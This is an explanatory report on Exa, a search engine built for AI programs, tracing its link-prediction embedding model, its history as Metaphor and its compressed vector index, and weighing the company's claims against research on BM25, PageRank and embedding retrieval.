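# Exa: a web search engine built for AI systems, and the search models it is training

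## How web search works, and what an AI system needs from it

Exa is a web search engine for computer programs. Will Bryk and Jeff Wang founded the San Francisco company in 2021. It keeps its own index of the web and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A developer's program sends Exa a query in ordinary language and gets back a ranked list of pages with their text or the most relevant passages, which the company calls highlights. Most programs that use it contain a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They include chatbots, research tools and coding assistants such as Cursor. Bryk says in *The next generation of search* that more than 900,000 developers use Exa. In late 2026 a thousand searches cost between $4 and $12, depending on how much work each one involves, according to Exa's *Start searching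 for free*.

The company's case for a new engine rests on a claim about how older engines work, and the claim is only partly right.

### Matching words

A search engine collects and indexes web pages before anyone searches. Its crawler downloads a page, follows the links on it to download more pages, and repeats the process, revisiting pages that change. From these pages the engine builds an inverted index, which, like the index at the back of a book, lists the documents that contain each word. To answer a query, the engine looks up the list for each word and compares the lists, which is fast even with billions of pages.

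The lists are long, so the engine also needs a score. The standard one is BM25, a formula that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, trace back to work of the 1970s and 1980s. In a common version, document *D* gets this score for query *Q*:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\ln\frac{N-n_q+0.5}{n_q+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_q\,(k_1+1)}{f_q+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

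The logarithm gives each query word *q* a weight, which is higher for rarer words. *N* is the number of documents in the index, and *n* is the number that contain the word. In the fraction, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |*D*| is the document's length in words, and *L* is the average document length. The constant *k*₁, often 1.2, makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before. The constant *b*, often 0.75, lowers the scores of long documents because they tend to contain more of every word.

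Take a collection of a million pages in which "shirts" occurs on 10,000, "stripes" on 1,000 and "without" on 200,000. (The numbers are made up.) The three weights come to 4.6, 6.9 and 1.4. Now score two pages of eight words each, with eight as the average length:

- Page A: "Cotton shirts with blue stripes and white stripes"
- Page B: "Plain white cotton shirts in one solid colour"

On a page of average length, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once and 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2), or 1.375, for a word that occurs twice. For the query "shirts without stripes", page A therefore scores 4.6 + 6.9 × 1.375 = 14.1, and page B scores 4.6.

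Page A, the one about striped shirts, scores three times as high as the other page. "Without" doesn't affect either score, since neither page contains it. Even a page that read "Cotton shirts without stripes, plain white or blue" would score 12.9, lower than page A, because page A mentions stripes twice.

Word counts are also easy to fake, since the owner of a page can repeat a word as often as they like. Bryk (2025), in *Building a Smarter AI Agent with Neural RAG*, a conference talk, names PageRank as the big insight of the early Google. PageRank measures a page's authority from the links that point to it. Imagine a reader who clicks links at random and now and then jumps to a random page instead. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends there:

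$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{\ell(q)}$$

Here *ℓ*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *d*, usually 0.85, is the chance that the reader follows a link. Suppose the web has three pages, X, Y and Z, where X and Y both link to Z and Z links to X. The equations give Z 0.49, X 0.46 and Y 0.05. X has only one incoming link, but it comes from the most important page. PageRank takes no account of the query, so an engine combines it with a score that does. (Links also matter to Exa, which trained its first model to predict them.)

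### Matching meanings

Exa instead starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. A neural network called an embedding model produces them, after being trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The engine computes an embedding for every page in advance and stores them in a vector database, which can quickly find the embeddings closest to a given one. When a query arrives, the engine embeds it too and fetches the pages with the closest embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

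Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them comes with a label. For a toy version, let the first number say how far a text is about shirts and let the second run from −1 for plain to +1 for striped. Page A sits at (0.8, 0.6) and page B at (0.8, −0.6). If the model places "shirts without stripes" at (0.6, −0.8), then:

- Page A: 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.8) × 0.6 = 0
- Page B: 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.96

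Page B, the one about plain shirts, scores higher even though it contains neither "without" nor "stripes". But a model that gave most weight to the word "stripes" might place the query at (0.6, 0.8), which would swap the two scores. The arithmetic has no step for handling "without", so the ranking depends on what the model learned in training.

Bryk says that Exa's engine did return shirts without stripes when it launched in November 2022. Research on other companies' models suggests that queries with negation are hard for embeddings. The NevIR test consists of pairs of nearly identical documents that differ by a negation, with one query for each document. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing scores 25%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, scored 2%. Fifteen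 of the sixteen embedding models also scored below 25%, and the other scored 39%.

Embedding models also have trouble with queries of the form "X but not Y". Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, tested four models on 3,452 such queries over about 90,000 documents. The models put the right document in the top five results about 94% of the time, but they also put the excluded document there 73% to 89% of the time. To reduce this, the researchers used a language model to pick out the unwanted part of the query, then subtracted a fraction of each document's similarity to that part from the document's score. With a fraction of 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five 39% to 54% of the time, and the models found the right document almost as often as before.

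Neither study included Exa's models, but Exa tells developers to phrase preferences positively, because wording such as "avoid content farms" retrieves the pages it names. The company's favourite example is therefore of a type that it advises customers to avoid. The complaint about striped shirts in Exa's *A Perfect Search Engine* concerns Google Images, which has to match words to pictures. Embeddings can also do that, with one model for text and another for images. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) ranks images by the same dot product, and identifies pictures that show both the wanted and the unwanted thing as the hardest to move down the ranking.

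Embeddings handle synonyms better than BM25 does. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) replaced the key words in the documents of a small search task with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while a leading embedding model's fell by 39%.

The same paper has bad news for a stronger claim. In the 2025 talk Bryk argued that an embedding can be as large as one likes, so that in the limit it would "just destroy keywords". Weller and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n* there must be some query that ranks exactly those *k* on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between their scores and all the others. Then the embedding needs at least this many numbers:

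$$d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

This is because each set of documents needs its own query embedding, these embeddings must be at least 2γ apart, and a sphere in *d* dimensions can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. With γ at 0.1 and ten billion pages, embeddings need at least 809 dimensions for sets of 100 documents and at least 7,137 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

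Nobody will ever ask for most of those sets, so the theorem alone doesn't show that embeddings fail in practice. The paper therefore includes a very easy test, with 50,000 short documents that each list what a person likes and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their first 100 results, while BM25 found nearly all of them.

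That test measures recall, the share of all correct results that a search finds. Precision is the share of returned results that are correct. *A Perfect Search Engine* gives the example of a query with 387 correct answers. An engine that returned 400 results, 300 of them correct, would have a precision of 75% and a recall of 78%.

Keyword search and embedding search fail in different cases, so many engineers use hybrid retrieval, which merges the results of both. A second model, called a reranker, then reorders the best candidates. It is more accurate because it processes the query and the page together, but this also makes it slower, since its scores can't be computed before the query arrives.

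*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses NevIR's pairs, to test a hybrid that gave embeddings a weight of 0.70, and BM25 and a learned variant of word matching 0.15 each. The hybrid ranked the right passage above its negated counterpart for 52% of queries, barely better than chance. After a language model graded the top 20 results, this rose to 77%, and the share of queries for which the right passage came first in the whole list rose from 34% to 59%. If a search engine reliably handles "shirts without stripes", a step like this may be a good part of the reason.

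### What Google already does

*A Perfect Search Engine* describes Google and Bing as matching the keywords in a query to documents on the web, much as they did a decade ago. Bryk conceded in the 2025 talk that this keyword account of Google is a simplification.

Google introduced RankBrain, a machine-learning system, in 2015. According to a Google explanation quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, RankBrain helps it return relevant pages even when they lack the exact words of the search. Exa says the same of embeddings. Google added neural matching, which compares representations of the concepts in queries and pages, in 2018, and the language model BERT in 2019. According to Google's *How AI powers great search results*, all three help rank results, while a later model, MUM, had only specialised uses. After asking Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, Search Engine Land reported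 that the three systems work on many, if not most, queries. PageRank has changed a good deal since 1998, but Google still counts it among its core ranking systems.

Google also works in stages. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* reports evidence from the US antitrust case against the company. Nayak described a process that starts with tens of thousands of candidate pages, uses a range of signals to cut them to several hundred, and then applies machine learning to those.

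Google and Exa differ mostly in design and purpose. Google built its engine for people who type a few words, scan a page of links and click, and it earns its money from the advertisements beside those links. In *Exa is Building the Search Engine for the AI Era*, Bryk objects to rankings shaped by human clicks and to the industry that tries to win positions in them. Exa charges for each request, so it places no advertisements and doesn't need a page that people enjoy looking at.

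A developer can also give an AI system Google's results. Several companies sell the contents of Google's search engine results page, or SERP, in a form that programs can use. Bryk calls such services wrappers because they resell or reprocess another engine's results and have no web index of their own, and he says that most companies selling "AI search" are wrappers. Bryk competes with them, and the essay appeared in the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led Exa's latest funding round. A wrapper isn't necessarily worse, since it benefits from Google's index and what Google has learned about ranking, but it can't change either.

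### When the searcher is a program

Language models need search because they don't contain the web. Bryk roughly estimates that GPT-4 takes up less than ten terabytes, while the documents on the web take up more than a million terabytes. The web also keeps changing after a model's training ends. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic form, in which a search system collects documents relevant to the user's question and passes them to the language model, which writes the answer. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes several steps towards a goal, such as searching, reading and searching again. The search engine it uses is called its search backend.

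Web search usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but not always. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies and scored each model's answers to the prompts for which it chose to search. On a five-point scale, the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat rose from 2.8 without search to 3.5 with it. Accuracy also rose for the Grok and DeepSeek models, but fell from 3.4 to 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched on 83% of the prompts.

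Programs search more than people do. In conversations that 613 users donated to the same study, the chatbots made a median of two to four searches per prompt, depending on the platform. Harder questions take many more. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the median ranged from 14 to 33 searches per question across models, and the model that searched least was the most accurate. *DeepStress* (2026) found that GPT-based agents searched more when set to reason harder, and generally even more when the documents they got back were poor. A bad search engine therefore gives its customer worse evidence and more searches to pay for.

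AI systems' queries are also longer than people's, but by less than Exa's pitch suggests. People typically type two to four words. Bryk expects an AI assistant to send several paragraphs about its user and the task, but Amani and colleagues found that nearly all of the chatbots' queries were under 10 to 15 words. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14.4 million requests to a search service for AI agents, reports averages of about 8 words for fact-finding and 13 for questions that call for reasoning. Agents can even shorten the questions they receive. When Pezzuti and colleagues gave two small open models questions averaging nearly 16 words, the models broke them up into searches of eight or nine words.

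Agents may write short queries because their developers had older engines in mind, but the logs aren't enough to tell. Exa's API lets an agent add context by sending an "objective" with the query, which describes the larger task that the search is part of.

A person wants links to choose from, but a language model needs the text itself, and someone pays for every token of it. (A token is the unit in which language models read, write and are billed, about three quarters of an English word.) Ten pages of 1,500 words each come to about 20,000 tokens. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes*, the agents had accumulated between 52,000 and 86,000 tokens by the end of a typical question. Exa offers highlights, which are passages from a page, to reduce the amount of text a model has to read. Exa says they cut token use tenfold compared with full text, which would bring those ten pages down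 to about 2,000 tokens, but this only helps if the passages contain the answer.

A program can also get through far more results than a person. Someone looking for a restaurant needs a few good suggestions near the top of the list, so precision matters most. An investor's agent that compiles every company in a field needs recall, and can check thousands of candidates to get it. But programs don't click on results, so, as Ning and colleagues point out, their logs don't show which results were useful. An engine for AI has to learn what a good result is in some other way.

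Finally, AI systems differ in how long they can wait for results. In the same logs, 56% of an agent's successive requests came within ten seconds of each other and 89% within a minute. An agent that makes 30 searches one after another, at a second each, spends half a minute on search, and even one slow search is too long a delay for a voice assistant. A research agent that works in the background can take many minutes. Exa sells search for both uses. Its ordinary search takes between 300 milliseconds and a second, and earlier in 2026 it quoted 12 to 40 seconds for its most thorough search (Exa, 2026). For longer jobs it offers its own agent, which runs in the background and costs from about one cent to a dollar per run at fixed levels of effort.

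## 2021 to 2023: a model trained to predict links

Exa was called Metaphor until January 2024. Bryk and Wang were college roommates and built a small search engine together as students. According to Y Combinator's *Exa*, both studied computer science at Harvard. Bryk then worked as an engineer at Cresta, a machine-learning startup, and Wang worked at Plaid, a financial technology company. Wang's entry gives 2023 as the year of the move to Exa, so Wang may not have worked on it full-time at first.

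The idea came from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could follow a paragraph of instructions, while Google still returned striped shirts for "shirts without stripes". In the summer of 2021 the company joined Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new startups, with the pitch that it would be better than Google. It raised a couple of million dollars and spent half of that on a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. Bryk says the team then did research for a year and a half without talking to a single customer, and advises other founders not to do the same. The team tried various datasets and variants of the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, until one training run began to work well.

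### Predicting the page behind a link

People who share a link usually say something about it first. Someone might write that they found an amazing article on the history of Rome's architecture, then paste the address. According to Exa's *Building Search for the Post-ChatGPT World* (2023), the key insight is that the words around a link reveal both what the page is about and how good it is.

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token of a text. Metaphor took passages that led up to a link, hid the link, and trained a model to predict which page it pointed to. No one had to label the data, because whoever wrote each passage had already supplied the right answer. In a 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Example Engine*, Bryk put the number of these predictions at hundreds of millions. In 2025, he put it at billions in Latent Space's *Beating Google at Search with Neural PageRank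 and $5M of H200s*.

Unlike GPT-3, which outputs tokens, Metaphor's model turned the passage into an embedding, and the engine looked for the pages whose embeddings were closest. GPT-3 picks each token from a fixed list of about 50,000, but the web has billions of pages and gains more every day. A model could write out a page's address token by token, but it would have to memorise addresses, and language models that try this often invent them.

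Bryk has described the method up to this point, but Exa hasn't published the formula it trained with. The rest of this explanation is a reconstruction from the usual way of training embedding models for search, called contrastive learning. The model computes an embedding *q* for the passage, *d*⁺ for the page that the hidden link points to, and *d*₁ to *d*ₘ for some other pages, which serve as false answers. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is:

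$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{\,q\cdot d^{+}/\tau}}{e^{\,q\cdot d^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{\,q\cdot d_i/\tau}}$$

Each dot product is a page's score. The fraction converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the loss is low when the true page's share is close to 1. The constant *τ*, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in scores affect the shares.

Suppose the passage is "check out this really cool aerospace startup" and the hidden link goes to SpaceX, which is Bryk's own example. The three false pages and all the numbers here are made up, with *τ* at 0.1:

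| Page | Score before training | Share | Score after training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's home page (true link) | 0.6 | 26% | 0.8 | 95% |
| "Ten aerospace startups to watch" | 0.7 | 70% | 0.5 | 5% |
| An airline's home page | 0.4 | 4% | 0.3 | 1% |
| A Python tutorial | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | under 0.1% |

At first the list article scores higher than the true page, and the loss is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. Each training step raises the true page's score and lowers those of the false pages in proportion to their shares, so about 95% of the total reduction falls on the list article and almost none on the Python tutorial. When the scores reach the values on the right, the loss is 0.06.

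The list article probably shares more words with the passage than SpaceX's home page does. But to lower the loss, the model has to learn that "check out this startup" is followed by a link to a company, not to an article about companies. This fits what Metaphor became known for. *Announcing Exa* (Bryk, 2024) shows a search for startups working on climate change that returned ten companies' own sites. Several of these results mention neither "startup" nor "climate change" in the text displayed. Bryk chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often this worked.

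In practice, a training step uses many more than three false pages. The easiest place to get them is the batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. In a batch of 1,000 passages, the links from the other 999 can all serve as false answers for any one passage. Some of them will be good answers that the passage happens not to link to. Another rocket company's home page would count as wrong here, but over many passages it will also appear as the true link.

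### Is it a neural PageRank?

Bryk told Latent Space that link prediction is "like a neural PageRank". If everyone shares the same Paul Graham essay on fundraising, the model becomes more likely to predict it, and so learns that the essay is important. Bryk also called the method "strictly more powerful", because people refer to that essay in many ways and the model learns all of them.

The second half of the argument is sound. PageRank gives a page one value, whatever the query, and counts a link as a vote for the page even when the text around it criticizes the page. A model trained on that text can tell praise from mockery, and can connect the essay to "how do I get investors to reply" as well as to "fundraising". But Google was already indexing the words of a link under the page it pointed to in 1998, so the fair comparison is with PageRank and link text together. Unlike that combination,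 a neural model can match wordings that nobody has used in a link.

Whether the model learns importance is less certain, and depends on where the false pages come from. Suppose two essays on fundraising, A and B, suit a query equally well, but nine times as many people link to A, both after passages like the query and overall. If training draws its false pages evenly from the whole web, A and B appear as false answers equally often, and a fully trained model will score A higher by *τ* ln 9, or 0.22 at a temperature of 0.1. That is the effect Bryk describes. But if the false pages come from the batch, A also appears as a false answer nine times as often as B, so the two effects cancel and the essays get the same score. Engineers can correct for this, and Exa may well have done so, but training a model to predict links doesn't by itself produce a "neural PageRank".

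"Strictly" is wrong in any case, because PageRank uses information that this training objective leaves out. In the three-page web from the PageRank explanation, X scores almost as high as Z with half as many incoming links. In link prediction, Z would be the right answer twice and X once, and a link from an obscure forum would count as much as one from a leading newspaper. Bryk's remedy is to choose training data with high-quality sources. That could work, but then the company decides which sources have authority, whereas PageRank calculates it from the links.

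The podcast's host raised a harder case, a good essay that few people share. Bryk repeated his point about training data, but that data helps only if it includes a link to the essay. For a new or unlinked page, the model has only the page's text. It can still compute an embedding from the text and place the page near similar pages that people did recommend. PageRank does worse here, since it gives every unlinked page the same minimum score. But the model can't distinguish an essay that readers would have praised from a similar one that they wouldn't have.

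Exact names were another weakness. People may introduce a link to a LinkedIn profile in many ways, and two people with similar careers may get similar embeddings. Bryk conceded to Asplund, in *Will Bryk, CEO of Exa, on building search for AI agents*, that keywords work better for queries such as "William Bryk LinkedIn", and the company eventually offered keyword search as well.

Metaphor could also get simple facts wrong. When The Decoder, a German technology site, asked the test version for the capital of Germany, it ranked the Wikipedia article on Bonn first, Frankfurt second and Berlin third. This was only one query, but the site reported that other examples were easy to find. People seldom share a link to tell someone the capital of Germany, so the training data may have contained few passages of that kind.

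In 2024 Bryk was franker about the limits of embeddings than in the later talk, which described them as destroying keywords. "Embeddings actually feel to me like the past," Bryk told The Cognitive Revolution, because a single dot product loses too much information. Bryk's example was a search for startups that apply AI to law, are based in the Bay Area and have founders with experience in the programming language Rust. One embedding can't hold a growing list of conditions, and a law startup's website rarely mentions which programming languages its founders know. Finding these startups would require information from several pages, which a model trained to pick one page can't combine.

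Bryk still preferred to start with embeddings. If a search engine first narrows the web by keywords, as Bryk believes Google does, later reordering can't recover a relevant page that this step drops. For example, a startup that applies AI to law might say only that it runs machine-learning algorithms on legal documents, so a keyword search for its category could miss it.

### Queries that end in a colon

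Metaphor opened to the public in November 2022, at first to people who signed in with an account on the chat service Discord. Its website described it as a strange kind of autocomplete that could only respond with links. The Decoder reported that queries worked best if they ended with a colon or broke off mid-sentence. Someone who wanted to learn Python was supposed to type "I think the best way to learn Python is", and someone who wanted a guide to the image generator DALL-E was supposed to type "Here's a great DALL-E tutorial:".

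This was because the model had learned from passages that lead up to a link, and people don't introduce links with "python tutorial beginner". A query written as an introduction was closer to the training data, so the model's prediction was more reliable. The wording also gave users some control over the results. Bryk recommended ending a query with an opening bracket, the word "startup" and a colon, because what follows those characters on the web is nearly always a startup's home page.

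GPT-3 had been awkward in the same way. It continued whatever text it received, so users had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they wanted. OpenAI made ChatGPT easier to use by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. Bryk said in 2024 that Metaphor hadn't put much effort into similar training, partly because it makes a model less controllable and partly because Metaphor's customers could have ChatGPT write the queries.

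The company had a lighter solution, called autoprompt. If a developer switched it on, a language model rewrote the query as an introduction to a link before the search began. In *LlamaIndex + Metaphor*, Liu, Wang and Hoffman gave an AI agent access to Metaphor and asked it for the best restaurants in Toronto. The agent searched for "best restaurants in Toronto", and autoprompt changed this to "Here's a link to the best restaurant in Toronto:". (Wang is Metaphor's co-founder, and Liu runs LlamaIndex, which makes software for connecting language models to data.)

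All ten results were restaurants' own websites rather than list articles, so the rewriting had got the type of page right. The agent presented all ten, including a chain whose page was titled "Select A Restaurant", as some of the best in the city, but it had received only titles and addresses and couldn't tell from those whether they were.

In a second example, dated 20 August 2023, the agent had to summarise the past month's news on superconductors. Autoprompt turned "superconductors" into "Here is an interesting article about superconductors:". The agent reported that South Korean scientists had published findings on a material, LK-99, that conducts electricity with almost no resistance at 30 degrees Celsius. It left out that several laboratories had already tried and failed to reproduce the result. The trace doesn't show which articles the search found, but the word "interesting" may have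 favoured articles that reported the claim, because people use it more often for startling claims than for corrections.

Rewriting a query also can't supply what the user left out. In early 2025, the host of Latent Space searched Exa for people writing about "learning in public" and got results about public schools. Among programmers, the phrase means publishing notes on what one is learning. Bryk replied that a search box was the wrong interface, and that a language model with full knowledge of the user should write the query. He called Autoprompt "a very light version" of that.

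### ChatGPT and the turn to an API

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after Metaphor's launch. Metaphor had built a search engine that understood questions, but now anyone could ask ChatGPT a question and get an answer without searching. Exa says the team was surprised and worried that better search no longer mattered.

Developers building applications on language models asked whether their programs could use Metaphor's search. The company at first replied that it had no API, Bryk told Asplund, but the requests kept coming. Language models lacked much of the web and often invented facts, and search could help with both. By August 2023 the developers' requests had led the company to a new hypothesis, that language models would soon make more searches than people.

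The first version that Bryk built stored the first 1,024 tokens of every page, mostly to help with debugging. When these developers asked for the content of pages, the company could start supplying it with little extra work. Bryk says the product took off at that point.

More recent accounts make the change look planned. In May 2026 Bryk wrote that the founders had known AI systems would one day need a new kind of search engine. But Cerebral Valley's *Exa (prev. Metaphor) aims to reshape web search* (2024) quotes him as saying that the company was originally redesigning search for human consumers, and that the big realisation came after ChatGPT. He told Asplund much the same. The earlier version is more believable because it is closer to the events and fits Metaphor's launch without an API.

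The new customers suited what the company had built. A program can easily phrase a query as the introduction to a link, and it can read ten unfamiliar websites faster than a person can read one. Metaphor announced the general availability of its API on 7 August 2023, according to *Metaphor Search API* (2023), a listing on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products. Developers got 1,000 free requests a month, a choice between neural and keyword search, and the cleaned-up content of any page in the results. By February 2024, when the company had seven employees, more than 4,000 developers had signed up.

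*Exa raises $250M Series C to build the search engine for AIs* (Bryk, 2026) calls this the first web search API for AI and dates its announcement to early 2023. Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend, because programs could already search the web through Microsoft's Bing API or services that copied Google's results. Bryk wrote in January 2024 that most of Exa's customers had tried these first. LlamaIndex also already had a Bing tool for AI agents when it added Metaphor.

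Brave, which makes a web browser and has its own index, is a closer rival for the title. It launched a search API in May 2023, according to AlternativeTo's *Brave launches its groundbreaking Search API*. That was about three months before Metaphor's general release. Brave said at the time that the API should especially benefit developers of AI and large language models. The timing was good for both companies because, as Brave later told Cerebral Valley, Microsoft had sharply raised Bing's API prices after its large investment in OpenAI.

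Metaphor may have given some developers access earlier in 2023, which would put it ahead of Brave, but Bryk gives no date and cites no document. The claim is more plausible if "for AI" means that the company designed the search around what language models need. Liu and colleagues used that sense in August 2023, when they wrote that agents had never had a search tool tailored to them. Even in that sense, Metaphor did not start out designing for AI, since it had trained its model for people and found out afterwards that programs were better at using it.

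## 2024 to mid-2025: building an index of billions of pages

In July 2024, about six months after it dropped the name Metaphor, Exa (2024) announced $22 million in seed and Series A funding, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, with Nvidia's venture arm and Y Combinator also investing. The Series A was $17 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that represented Exa. Bloomberg's *Benchmark Bets Big on Exa* (2025) reports that the company's later valuation of $700 million was ten times as high, which would put its value in July 2024 at about $70 million.

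By then Exa's customers included venture capital firms looking for very specific startups and AI teams assembling training data. Both wanted long lists of results rather than ten links. Exa's model could match queries to pages by meaning, but using it on the whole web required a vector database that could search billions of embeddings in a fraction of a second. In a post on 17 December 2024, Exa described the database it had built. According to the company, a search takes under 100 milliseconds, has "high recall" and needs less memory than a gaming PC has.

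### Shrinking the embeddings

Exa's model turned each page into 4,096 numbers, each 16 bits (2 bytes) long, so a billion pages take up about 8.2 terabytes. Disks can store this cheaply, but they are too slow for a search that may have to read all of it, and holding it in working memory takes several large servers.

The first step was to keep only the first 256 numbers of each embedding. With an ordinary embedding this would be reckless, because nothing in training makes the early numbers more important than the late ones. Exa therefore used Matryoshka training, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. For each example, training computes the loss several times, first on a short prefix of the embeddings and then on longer ones, and minimises the sum:

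$$L_{\text{total}}=\sum_{m\in\{32,\,64,\,\dots,\,4096\}}L\big(q_{1:m},\,d_{1:m}\big)$$

Here *L* can be a contrastive loss like the one in the link-prediction example, and the subscript means the first *m* numbers of the query's and the page's embeddings. If the prefixes double in length from 32 to 4,096, the first 32 numbers affect all eight terms of the sum and the last 2,048 affect only one. The model does best if it encodes broad distinctions, such as whether a page is about law or cooking, in the first numbers and finer ones in later numbers.

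This cut brings a billion pages down to 512 gigabytes. Exa's post calls it a 20-fold saving, but 4,096 divided by 256 is 16.

The second step, binary quantisation, replaces each remaining number with +1 if it is above zero and −1 if it isn't, so each takes only one bit to store.

| Embedding of a page | Bytes per page | One billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 numbers of 16 bits | 8,192 | 8.2 TB |
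| 256 numbers of 16 bits | 512 | 512 GB |
| 256 numbers of 1 bit | 32 | 32 GB |

Many gaming PCs have 32 gigabytes of memory, so Exa's comparison is about right for one billion pages, though not for many billions.

The usual way to search one-bit embeddings is to reduce the query to signs as well and count the positions in which it differs from each page. Exa found this too lossy and kept the query's numbers uncompressed. A toy example with four numbers shows the difference. Let the query be (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.3), and take two pages:

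- Page A: (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4), with the signs + + + +
- Page B: (−0.6, −0.3, 0.5, 0.5), with the signs − − + +

The query's signs are + − + +, which differ from each page's signs in one position, so counting differences gives a tie. But page A differs where the query's number is close to zero, and page B differs where it is largest. Using the query's full numbers instead of its signs, page A scores 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.5 and page B scores −0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.1. The dot products of the full embeddings, 0.91 and −0.05, put the pages in the same order. Storing the full numbers takes almost no extra memory because there is only one query.

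This approach, which Exa calls novel, uses an older principle. Product quantisation, a compression method from 2011, also splits embeddings into short pieces. *Vector Search at Scale (HNSW, IVF-PQ, DiskANN)* describes how such systems use a lookup table to compare an uncompressed query with compressed documents.

Exa also uses lookup tables. Four signs can form only 16 patterns, so for each group of four numbers in the query, the engine can calculate all 16 possible sums in advance. The totals of 1.5 and 0.1 above are two of the 16 entries for that group. A 256-number query has 64 groups, so scoring a page takes 64 lookups instead of 256 additions and subtractions, which fits Exa's figure of a quarter. Exa keeps all the tables in the processor's registers, which are faster than any other memory. If each entry takes one byte, the 64 tables take 1,024 bytes and would fit in the vector registers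 of many server processors, which hold 2,048 bytes.

### Searching one page in a thousand

Even at 32 bytes per page, searching every page is slow. A server that reads 100 gigabytes of memory per second would need about a third of a second to read 32 gigabytes for a single query. Exa therefore sorted its pages into 100,000 clusters of similar embeddings. The engine finds the cluster closest to the query and searches only that one and its neighbours.

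With a billion pages, the average cluster contains 10,000 pages. If the engine searches 100 clusters, it scores a million pages, or one in a thousand. It also compares the query with the centres of all 100,000 clusters, which lowers the saving to about 900-fold. Exa reports a gain of roughly 1,000 times, so it probably searches about 100 clusters per query. At the same reading speed, the time falls from a third of a second to a third of a millisecond.

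The drawback is that the engine can't find a page in a cluster it skips. A page about the legal rules for delivery drones might be in a cluster on aviation law, so a query for drone startups that searches only clusters of company websites would miss it. Searching more clusters reduces this risk but takes more time.

Customers also want to restrict a search to certain dates, websites or words. Many vector databases use graph-based methods such as HNSW, which link each embedding to similar ones and follow the links towards the query. A strict filter removes most of the linked pages, so the search can get stuck. For its filters, Exa keeps an inverted index, which lists the pages that match each value, and scores only those pages. If a filter leaves 100,000 pages out of a billion, the engine can score them all with a tenth of the work of an ordinary search.

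After the first search, the engine fetches more results than it needs and reranks them with the uncompressed data. Exa acknowledges in its post that the compression loses information, but says this is "nothing some reranking can't fix". In independent tests, reranking recovered most of the loss, but not all of it. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) tested 33 embedding models on 551 small search tasks. Reducing the embeddings to one bit per number lowered scores on a measure of the first ten results by an average of 6.5 points out of 100. Rescoring the top 100 candidates with the original embeddings reduced the loss to 0.9 points.

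However, the collections in these tasks averaged fewer than 6,000 documents, so the top 100 made up nearly 2% of each collection. The same share of a billion pages would be 17 million candidates, far more than an engine can rerank for each query. Reranking cannot recover a relevant page that the compressed search ranks 50,000th on the web.

Exa also compresses more than this test did, since it cuts the dimensions first. *CQ-CiM* (2026) tested four models and found that one-bit embeddings got sharply worse at very low dimensions, while two-bit embeddings held up down to 128 dimensions. Elastic, which sells its own search software, warns in *RaBitQ binary quantization 101* that plain binary quantisation is often unacceptably lossy, and recommends a method that also stores corrections. However, Tateno found that a model's tolerance for one-bit compression depends on its training, and Exa trains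 its own model. Exa hasn't given a figure for the recall it loses.

The comparison with a gaming PC also leaves out the data for reranking. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) points out that rescoring still requires storing the precise embeddings, so only the index for the first search gets smaller. Exa can keep the other 8.2 terabytes on disks because reranking 1,000 candidates means reading only about 8 megabytes.

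Exa later chose a commercial database instead of its own for entity search, as it explained in an interview with the supplier, Zilliz, but it kept the main web index on its own systems.

### Why keywords came back

Metaphor had let developers choose between neural and keyword search. By May 2025, Exa was arguing for running both at once. Its post *Serving BM25 with 50% memory reduction using a novel encoding scheme*, which Exa's *Researching at the frontier of web search* dates to that month, calls this hybrid the most powerful search architecture.

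One reason is that a page may contain several hundred different words, including names, part numbers and error codes, and 256 bits can't record them all. Keyword search also does well on long documents. BM25 scored 50 overall in Tateno's tests, against 65 for the best embedding model, but it came first among 38 systems on both of the long-document benchmarks.

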